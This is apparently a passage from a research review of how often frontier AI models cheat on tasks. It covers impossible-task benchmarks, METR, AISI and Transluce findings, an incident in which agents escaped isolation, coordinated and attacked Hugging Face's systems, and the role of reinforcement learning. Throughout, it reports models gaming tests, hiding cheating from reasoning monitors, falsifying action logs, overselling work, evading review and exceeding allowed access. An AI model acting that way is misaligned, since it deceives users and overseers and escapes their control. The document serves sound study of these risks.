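If a model had a general tendency to cheat, different benchmarks should give roughly similar results. In their terminal study, Roth and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. All four cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% of the problems in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often in the terminal tasks and least often in ImpossibleBench.

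Roth and colleagues conclude that each benchmark measures a distinct behaviour. The rankings only weakly support this, because when four models all have hack rates near 100% or near zero, their order can change by chance. But the difference in hack rates between benchmarks is too large to be chance, so a hack rate describes how a model behaves in a particular kind of environment. This is evidence against the models pursuing a single goal of scoring well everywhere, but reward hacking could still be widespread. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found it in every model they tested, in most of their eight settings.

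In all of these benchmarks, a model may also recognize that it is being tested. The note in the admin folder even states that the files are for validating benchmark tasks. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or it may cheat more freely because no real user depends on the result. Thaman did not mention evaluation or monitoring in his instructions, but says he did not study whether models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated. To find out, researchers would have to vary whether the agent believes its work is real while keeping the opportunity to cheat the same.

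The table sets out what each design can support.

| Design | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory tests (Zhong and colleagues) | That the agent broke the specification or changed the tests in order to pass | How often it cheats when an honest solution exists, or how often it tries and fails |
| Visible and held-out tests (Zhao and colleagues) | That visible tests overstate the quality of a program | Whether the agent took a shortcut or lacked the skill |
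| Several detectors with human review (Gabor and colleagues) | Which detectors catch known hacks in short programs | How many hacks escape every detector, or how well judges do on large projects |
| Planted files and bugs (Roth and colleagues for games, Roth and colleagues for terminal tasks) | That the agent accessed a file or triggered a bug, and how instructions change the rate | Whether it knew this was wrong, unless the instructions forbade it |
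| Logged multi-step workflows (Thaman) | How often known types of exploit occur, and how far precautions reduce them | The rate of new types of exploit that the rules do not cover |
| Research tasks with a separate evaluator (Huang and colleagues) | That hacking is far more common on open-ended tasks in this set | A clear violation where the protocol left room for judgement |
| Games with editable files (chess and tic-tac-toe) | That models will sometimes tamper with a game in order to win | How often agents cheat in ordinary work |

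## How often do frontier models cheat when nobody has planted an opportunity?

Evaluators have found models cheating on tests meant to measure something else, such as how long a task a model can finish or how well it can attack a computer system. Nobody planned these opportunities to cheat, so they are closer to what a model encounters in ordinary work than the ones planted in benchmarks built to measure cheating. The results are harder to interpret, though, because each group of evaluators applied its own definition of cheating after the fact and counted different things.

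### Asking a model not to cheat

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published early findings in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. On one task, METR tested whether different prompts would reduce reward hacking. The model reward hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat," and 70% when METR asked it not to reward hack. The rate was 95% when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. It was 70% when the prompt said that Stanford researchers would use the model's script in work on Alzheimer's disease and asked it not to take shortcuts.

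Rogero, who reprints these results, gives no sample sizes, but the figures are all multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 attempts per prompt. If so, even the difference between 95% and 70% could be chance (p ≈ 0.09), so we can't conclude that one wording helped or another backfired. Still, none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour on this task.

In Roth and colleagues' terminal tasks, general warnings were also much less effective than specific prohibitions. A general warning doesn't define cheating, so the model may still do things the user would consider cheating.

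### What evaluators count as cheating

Evaluators don't agree on this either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI centre tests models for the government, counts as cheating any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the instructions ruled it out and whether or not the model could have known. NIST uses this broad definition because it wants to know whether a score is valid. If a model looks up an answer that it was supposed to work out, the score overstates its ability, even if the lookup was innocent. The score also makes comparisons unfair to models that kept to the spirit of the task and scored lower as a result.

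NIST reports no cheating rates of its own but describes cases that other evaluators found. Scale AI, for example, caught models using search tools to look up answers to benchmark questions. Many of the benchmarks were on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. When Scale AI blocked access to the site, performance fell by about 15%.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating more narrowly, as taking an action outside the task's scope or against the rules in order to reach the goal by a route the task should not allow. AISI applied this definition to its tests of hacking skill, in which a model has to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers (a "flag") in a simulated computer system. The tasks require the model to attack, but only certain targets are allowed. A language model then read each run, including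 the written reasoning, and marked any cheating.

Every model AISI examined tried to cheat in some of its runs. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones.

The finding that every model cheated is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that cheats once in a thousand runs would very probably be caught at least once in a few thousand. Hacking tests also reward models for finding routes that a system's designers overlooked, and a model may look for such routes in the evaluation software too. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. AISI worked to reduce false alarms, but the rates are lower bounds only if few remain.

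AISI's other results are more worrying. When it asked models that had cheated whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, they did not reliably admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which may have been an honest misunderstanding. In other cases, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

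The reasoning often did not mention the cheating. AISI notes that Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote down any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating. METR argues in its *Progress Report* (2026) that monitoring a model's reasoning is likely to work, because the most advanced models need to reason in words to do hard tasks. Both can be right, since a single act of cheating can be easy. A developer could catch an elaborate scheme in the reasoning and still miss a simple lookup. In Thaman's benchmark of multi-step workflows, according to Rogero, 72% of exploits came with an explicit written rationale, so the share evidently varies a lot between settings.

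In one AISI test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. AISI found no damage or leak, but says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. In July 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of three real-world incidents in its own hacking evaluations. Rogero cites it as further evidence that models sometimes go as far as attacking outside systems.

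### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. METR tracks progress with the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gives models more than 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

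METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

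The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes that it could. Excluding these runs assumes that the remaining ones are typical, but several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate had no remaining runs. The highest estimate is also far longer than any task in the set. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model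 was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. It argues that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this much cheating, it would probably also have caught worse behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR could become more concerned if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because the model might have learned to hide it. In incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. A falling cheating rate could therefore mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better, and METR says that telling which would take deep access to a company's internal systems. From the rate alone, outsiders would learn little about the third link of the risk argument (that misbehaviour survives correction or escapes detection).

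METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Hard tasks inside the companies

A month earlier, METR had published its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR collected incidents from public documents, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. It rated each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deceptiveness (what the agent did to avoid detection).

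According to METR, agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to have done so. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks that try to measure a model's tendencies directly, and preferred to look at what agents had done during other work.

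A collection like this shows what kinds of misconduct occur, but not how often, because it includes only incidents that companies noticed and chose to report. The report does contain some rates from METR's own tests, and Rogero quotes one for an early version of MirrorCode, a set of tasks in which an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80% of its runs, mostly by trying to steal information from the software that would test its program. This rate is for only one model, on tasks that METR describes as taking people weeks.

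### Looking up the fix

Many coding benchmarks consist of real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so the answers are often on the internet. Jain audited one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, for the company Cursor in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. He had an AI agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The agent saw the problem and everything the model did, but not whether the run had passed. In 57% of the runs, the model found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's history, which included changes made after the bug was reported. The model had retrieved the answer in 63% of the successful runs.

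Jain then removed the history, blocked almost all internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The success rate fell much less than you would expect from the 63% figure. If the audited runs had the same 87.1% success rate, the model retrieved the answers to about 55% of all the problems, yet blocking retrieval lowered its success rate by only 14 percentage points. It could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those bugs without looking up the answers. Blocking internet access may also have cut off legitimate help such as documentation, in which case the retrieved answers helped even less.

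If cheating runs were counted as failures, as in METR's standard method, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% on the original benchmark, less than half its score when it could not cheat. This method can therefore badly underestimate a model's ability, at least when cheating takes less effort than solving the task honestly.

It is less clear whether looking up the answer was misconduct. On a related benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a bug reported in 2019 and found that the installed software no longer had it. The agent inferred that somebody had fixed the bug and looked for the fix. A professional programmer would do the same, and an employer would approve. This is cheating under NIST's definition, because the evaluator wanted to measure something else, but not obviously under AISI's. Other cases are clearer. In one, an agent obtained hidden test files and wrote the exact error message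 they checked for into its program.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5, in competition with the companies whose models it audited, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. He also reports no error rate for the auditing agent. But Composer 2.5 did worse than any other model in the comparison, falling from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro, and Cursor published that result, so embarrassing its rivals probably wasn't its only motive. For Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, the two scores were less than a point apart.

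Jain also notes that models tried to hack more often when told to keep working without stopping. These benchmarks belong to the SWE-bench family, whose maintainers have since removed later changes from the stored histories. Cursor's copies predated that fix.

According to Rogero, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and then located and decoded the answers online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures.

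### Coding sessions with real users

In all these cases, the model was being tested and may have known it. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published a study of what coding agents do for real users. The study looked for two kinds of behaviour in 8,600 sessions, which came from a public collection called SWE-chat and from the work of Transluce's own staff.

Transluce calls the first "overselling", in which the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to believe that the work is more complete, or better checked, than the session record supports. The agent need not have lied on purpose, but it must have been able to make an accurate statement easily, such as "I did not run the tests". The second is "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakens a monitoring or review process without the user's permission. Examples include merging code into a project's main version without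 authorization and falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved it.

Both are specification gaming if we think of the user as the grader, because an agent that falsely reports success gets the user's approval in a way the user did not intend.

Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Some sessions may have contained both, so the share with at least one is between 1.9% and 3.7%. A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as deploying unreviewed code.

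In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a product's design. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a choice for each one, recorded them as the user's decisions and saved the file for other agents to follow. The user was baffled to find decisions on questions they had never been asked. In a mild case, an agent checked several things properly but also listed a link on a web page as verified when it could not see the page.

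Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to refute each severe verdict. This second step removes false alarms but doesn't catch severe cases the judge missed, so the rates are more likely to be too low than too high. Transluce checked samples by hand while refining the judge's instructions. It also warns against comparing the models with one another, because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

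A rate of 2% is modest for a single user, but a company whose programmers start 1,000 sessions a day would have about 19 severe cases of monitor evasion a day if the rate held there. The observed cases support the first link of the risk argument more directly than any benchmark, because the systems were doing useful work for people who wanted the results. They are weaker evidence for the later links. An agent can oversell its work because it has learned that confident reports please people, without having any goal beyond the session. In the interview case, the user also noticed straight away.

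### Attempts, tasks and sessions

It would be tempting to line up these figures and conclude that models cheat forty times as often in tests as in real use.

| Finding | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, one task in 2025 | Attempts under the original prompt | 80% |
| METR, early MirrorCode tasks | Attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 | About 80% |
| Jain, SWE-bench Pro | Successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% |
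| Transluce, SWE-chat | Sessions with severe monitor evasion | 1.9% |
| Transluce, SWE-chat | Sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |

The rates have different denominators. A task counts as hacked if any one of several attempts cheats. If a model cheats in a fraction p of its attempts, independently each time, then the chance that it cheats at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model cheats on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it will cheat at least once in ten attempts on 40% of tasks. The ImpossibleBench rates are per task, with up to ten submissions, so they are higher than the rates per submission would be. In practice attempts are not independent, because a model that cheats on a task once will probably cheat on it again, and this brings the two rates closer together.

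A session is different again, since it may contain one request or a hundred. A rate of 2% per session could come from 20 requests that each have a 0.1% chance of severe misconduct. Jain's 63% excludes failed runs, so a model that cheated often but unsuccessfully would look better by his measure than by METR's.

The figures would not be comparable even if they were converted to the same unit. Transluce's cover only severe cases, while the others include any cheating that the evaluators detected. The tasks also differ, since METR chooses hard ones with automatic scoring, where an honest attempt may well fail and an exploit immediately raises the score. Users often ask for easy things, and the agent gets no automatic score. Transluce looked for false reports and weakened reviews, while Jain looked for retrieved answers, so an agent that found a bug fix online and told its user so would have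 counted as cheating in Jain's audit but not in Transluce's.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a flag as proof. Agents got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that was running with reduced safeguards.

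OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, investigate at the company for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

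Those 700 were at most a few percent of the agents OpenAI had launched. But of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified weakness, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce a valid flag for any task without solving it. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated, so they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented a check of that record, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

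Each agent had clear instructions to use only the specified weakness. Agents recognized in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical. They joined in anyway because they thought it would help the common effort and because they were inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances in order to gather information for the others, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its own score. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions.

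At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset also expressed a clear interest in falsifying the records of what they had done, and about 7% succeeded in faking some entries. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. In their reasoning, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. But a falsified record misleads a human investigator just as well, so this is evidence for the third link whatever the agents intended.

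OpenAI also had earlier chances to stop the behaviour. It acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Several of its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May. According to Rogero, OpenAI discovered that agents were exploiting one of its internal systems only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked their access, repaired the weaknesses they had used and continued training, but the agents found another way in within days. Rogero says that OpenAI repaired the environment but did not train the models to behave differently. The episode therefore shows that closing one route was not enough, but it does not show that the behaviour would survive a serious attempt to train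 it away.

There is also dispute about how likely such an incident would be with a released product. OpenAI maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues think the filters OpenAI had switched off for these tests would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this because it was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

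The agreed scope excluded several questions that matter more for the risk argument: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The investigators also could not run experiments on the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

Even within that scope, Wijk and colleagues could read only a small part of the material themselves. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and the researchers could not rule out that some had deliberately misled them. They also could not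 explain why a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on July 12, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that they had identified. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply after that, so nobody knows how much further the agents would have gone.

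## Does reinforcement learning cause reward hacking, and does more capability bring more of it?

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, so a model that has had more of it is usually also more capable. If that model cheats more, training may have taught it to cheat, or it may now be able to cheat in ways a weaker model could not. Tasks where cheating takes no skill can help separate these explanations. Cheating should increase on those tasks if training changed the model's inclinations, whereas a change in ability alone should increase cheating only where it is difficult.

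### Before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings that give a model an opportunity for specification gaming.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a feedback link from an angry customer more often than from a friendly one |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that suggests replacing the email assistant more often than one that suggests replacing a Slack assistant |
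| Sales | Logging invalid sales to reach a quota |
| Multiple choice, known score | Picking a wrong answer that, according to the prompt, will earn the most points |
| Multiple choice, known reward | Picking a misaligned action that earns a high reward |
| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Easy programming problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong result |
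| Hard programming problems | The same, on harder problems |

They ran these on four pairs of open models. In each pair, the developer had trained the earlier model with reinforcement learning, on problems that included mathematics and code, to produce the later one. The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of OLMo-3-32B.

The later model gamed more often in all four pairs. The relative increase ranged from 32% for OLMo to 170%, with DeepSeek at 56%. Averaged over the models, gaming became more common in seven of the eight settings. It rose by an average of 43% in the five non-coding settings and 301% in the three coding settings, which include data entry. A 301% increase means the rate quadrupled, but it could still be low if it started low.

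The coding figure probably overstates how much training changed the models' inclination to cheat. In data entry, the earlier models often made too little progress to have a chance to cheat. On the programming problems, a model has to write a mostly working program before it can get past the faulty test. Skill explains much less of the 43%, because withholding a link or picking an answer takes almost no skill. Another explanation for the difference, from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, is that the models did much of their training on code and may have learned similar exploits there.

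The researchers could not see the training environments, so they don't know whether faulty graders had rewarded cheating or whether long reasoning itself leads models to consider how they will be scored. The OLMo pair comes closest to separating the two explanations, because the earlier OLMo model had already learned to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning, and gaming still rose by 32%. But the models it imitated, R1 and QwQ-32B, game more than their own predecessors, so it may already have learned some gaming from them. The training that followed also included direct preference optimization, not just reinforcement learning. Anthropic has said that one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, wrote code tailored to particular tests partly because its training had rewarded this.

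Letting a trained model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six frontier models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. If effort made no difference, all six would move in the same direction about 1 time in 32, and even this overstates the evidence because the models were tested in the same settings. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed most, or tied for most, with no reasoning, so at least some of their cheating did not depend on it.

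Instructions could prevent some of the gaming. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit, gaming fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already seldom gamed. Invalid sales almost disappeared, but gaming on the programming problems fell much less. Telling models they could give up on an impossible task greatly reduced gaming in OpenAI's and xAI's models but had little or no effect on the others.

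### Cheating during training

Records of training runs are more direct evidence, because they show agents earning reward by cheating. Rogero reprints excerpts of models' reasoning in the middle of training, which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. In one excerpt, the model plans to get around a verification function by making it always return true.

Rogero remarks that it is almost a tautology that training reinforces successful cheating. A simplified calculation shows when it does. Suppose an agent cheats with probability p and otherwise makes an honest attempt. Cheating earns the reward with probability a, and an honest attempt earns it with probability q. The expected reward is

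J = pa + (1 − p)q

If training adjusts a parameter θ, with p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), then the slope it climbs is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(a − q)

Cheating therefore becomes more common when it brings more reward than honest work (a > q). Hard tasks favour cheating because they lower q. Because of the factor p, an exploit spreads slowly while the agent rarely tries it, and not at all if the agent never finds it. Greater capability works against cheating by raising q, but it also makes the agent better at finding and carrying out exploits.

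An experiment in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) comes close to the extreme case of q = 0. Four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, under five wordings of the prompt. Cheating rose under all five. Almost every submission that passed was a hack, usually one that manipulated the exit code, the number a program returns to indicate whether it succeeded. Two of the wordings delayed the rise and modestly reduced it. Under those two, the written reasoning of both Qwen models hid or disguised nearly all of their hacks, while Gemma-3-12B's usually acknowledged them.

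Developers who train larger coding agents on real bugs keep running into the exploit that Jain found, in which the agent looks up the programmers' own fix. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents searched a project's history for the fix or downloaded the repaired code from GitHub, so the developers disabled Git, the program that stores the history. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in a training run on Qwen3-32B. It measures the behaviour by counting commands such as "git log --all", but this count includes innocent looks at the history and misses any method not on the list.

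The Qwen Team compared training with and without a block on this exploit. Rogero reproduces the two curves, which plot the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified against training steps. Without the block, the agents learned to retrieve the answers with various Git commands. When the team blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried other commands to get around the block. The comparison is useful because it changes what the environment allows, whereas the before-and-after pairs differ in everything the developer did in between. But the unblocked agent could also look up answers during the test, so its score combines what it learned in training with answers it copied. The curves also don't show whether it would cheat on an unrelated task.

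In *Countdown-Code* (2026), three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned first from synthetic examples and then by reinforcement learning in an environment built to study reward hacking. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3% before training to 38% after both stages, though the examples may account for some of that increase. Qwen3-8B gives a cleaner measure of the effect of reinforcement learning, because its rate was still 3% after the examples and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning. The exploits on HumanEval also differed from those in training, so the models had learned something broader than a single trick. Rogero describes a separate test in which OpenAI's o3 increasingly favoured its grader over human instructions as training progressed.

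These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning on tasks with exploitable graders causes reward hacking, both on those tasks and on similar ones. They don't show that it would have the same effect with sound graders. Reinforcement learning is also not the only possible cause. Rogero mentions a model that learned from labelled X-rays to identify pneumonia partly by recognizing which hospital had taken the scan. The labels were presumably correct, though, so this is closer to the classifier that relied on rulers than to gaming a grader.

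Unwanted habits can also pass from the model that first learned them to later models. OpenAI trained a model using a reward model that was meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality but happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of its answers to fine-tune later models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

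Some developers now try to keep cheating from earning reward. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the agent's code ran in a separate environment for grading, so that the agent could not carry changes over into the checking software. A second model examined every passing submission, and those it judged to be hacks earned zero reward.

If such a judge catches a fraction d of successful hacks, cheating pays with probability a(1 − d), and training discourages it only if

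a(1 − d) < q

If an exploit always works and the agent can solve the task honestly 20% of the time, the judge has to catch more than 80% of hacks for hacking to earn less reward on average than honest work. If the agent can solve the task only 2% of the time, the judge has to catch more than 98%. The protection is therefore weakest on the hardest tasks. The judge's penalties can also backfire. Baker and colleagues found that penalizing a model for what its visible reasoning reveals can teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

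### Larger agents and sudden falls

The claim that more capable agents game their rewards more predates reasoning models. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested it in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the faulty rewards, measured the true reward separately, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

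The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell abruptly because the agent switched strategies once it reached a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a busy motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little, while those with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged.

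A hypothetical example shows how stopping can increase the reward. If the car merges, all 21 vehicles travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 25 and the average speed is 23.8, so the reward goes up. On a one-kilometre road, the average journey takes 50 seconds if the car merges. If it stops and takes ten minutes to travel the road, the other 20 cars take 40 seconds each, but the average journey rises to 67 seconds.

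Such a jump is hard to predict, because smaller agents that all merge give no hint of it. Whether there is a jump also depends on what one counts as a failure. In the pandemic simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the reward ignored the political damage of acting before the public could see a threat, but a health official might prefer the larger agents' policy.

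Training time mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, longer training on one of the faulty rewards first raised the true reward and then lowered it, much like the overoptimization curves for language models. But with four of the nine faulty rewards, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. One of these rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents mostly flew better, which also earned them more points in the real game.

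Extrapolating from these agents to language models is risky. The reward was the agents' only information about what their designers wanted, so greater capability could only make them better at earning it. A language model also gets instructions, which a more capable model usually understands better. Whether it uses its extra ability to follow the instructions or to get around them depends on how its developers trained it.

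### Why the trends conflict

Recent comparisons of weaker and stronger language models point in different directions, and Rogero calls the overall picture mixed.

| Evidence | Do more capable models cheat more? | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Jain's audit for Cursor | Generally yes, but not among GPT models | Looking up a fix counts as cheating |
| ImpossibleBench | Generally yes, but not among Claude models | Only successful cheating counts, and it takes skill |
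| SpecBench | No, they cheat less | Honest incompetence counts as cheating |
| AISI's hacking tests | No consistent pattern | The tests themselves reward finding overlooked routes |
| METR's programming tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model | One model, on tasks that can take people a day |

The results conflict partly because the benchmarks use different measures. As a model gets better at programming, it looks more honest in SpecBench and less honest in ImpossibleBench, even if its inclination to cheat stays the same.

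Task difficulty also affects how often models cheat. A stronger model can solve more of its predecessor's tasks honestly, leaving fewer on which cheating would help. But evaluators and users give stronger models harder tasks, where honest success is again unlikely. In Thaman's benchmark, models that never cheated on the standard tasks sometimes did so on harder variants. The cheating rate can therefore fall on a fixed set of tasks while staying level or rising in the work people actually assign. A fair comparison would match tasks by how often each model can solve them honestly, but none of the comparisons in the table does this.

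The exceptions for GPT and Claude models suggest that the developer matters too. Newer test results make this much clearer.

### What developers and testers report

Transformer describes a method OpenAI uses to estimate misbehaviour before release, in which a new model answers real requests that users had sent to an earlier one. On coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved about 0.25% of the time, well above the rate for GPT-5.5. Misbehaviour here means doing something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This is broader than reward hacking, since it includes made-up research results, which can be an attempt to get approval for work not done, but also uploads of sensitive data to unapproved services.

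According to OpenAI, the next model, GPT-6 Astra, reversed the increase. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If Sol's rate was again 0.25%, Sol drew about 135 flags and Astra about 68, a larger difference than chance would explain unless a few kinds of task produced most of the flags. OpenAI says it made improvements at every stage from the choice of pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It also concedes in Astra's system card that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the alignment evaluations can show.

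Anthropic's figures also fell between two models in 2026. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates on impossible coding problems of 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Mythos Preview. When the prompt discouraged hacking, the rates were 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 20.0% for Mythos Preview. All four rates are consistent with 40 attempts each, and if that was the sample size, neither difference between the models is statistically significant. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, the same kind of prompt cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, while Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

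Companies choose their own tests, so results from a single outside tester are more useful for comparing them. The security company Gray Swan runs models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. The table gives the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and the rest come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

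| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

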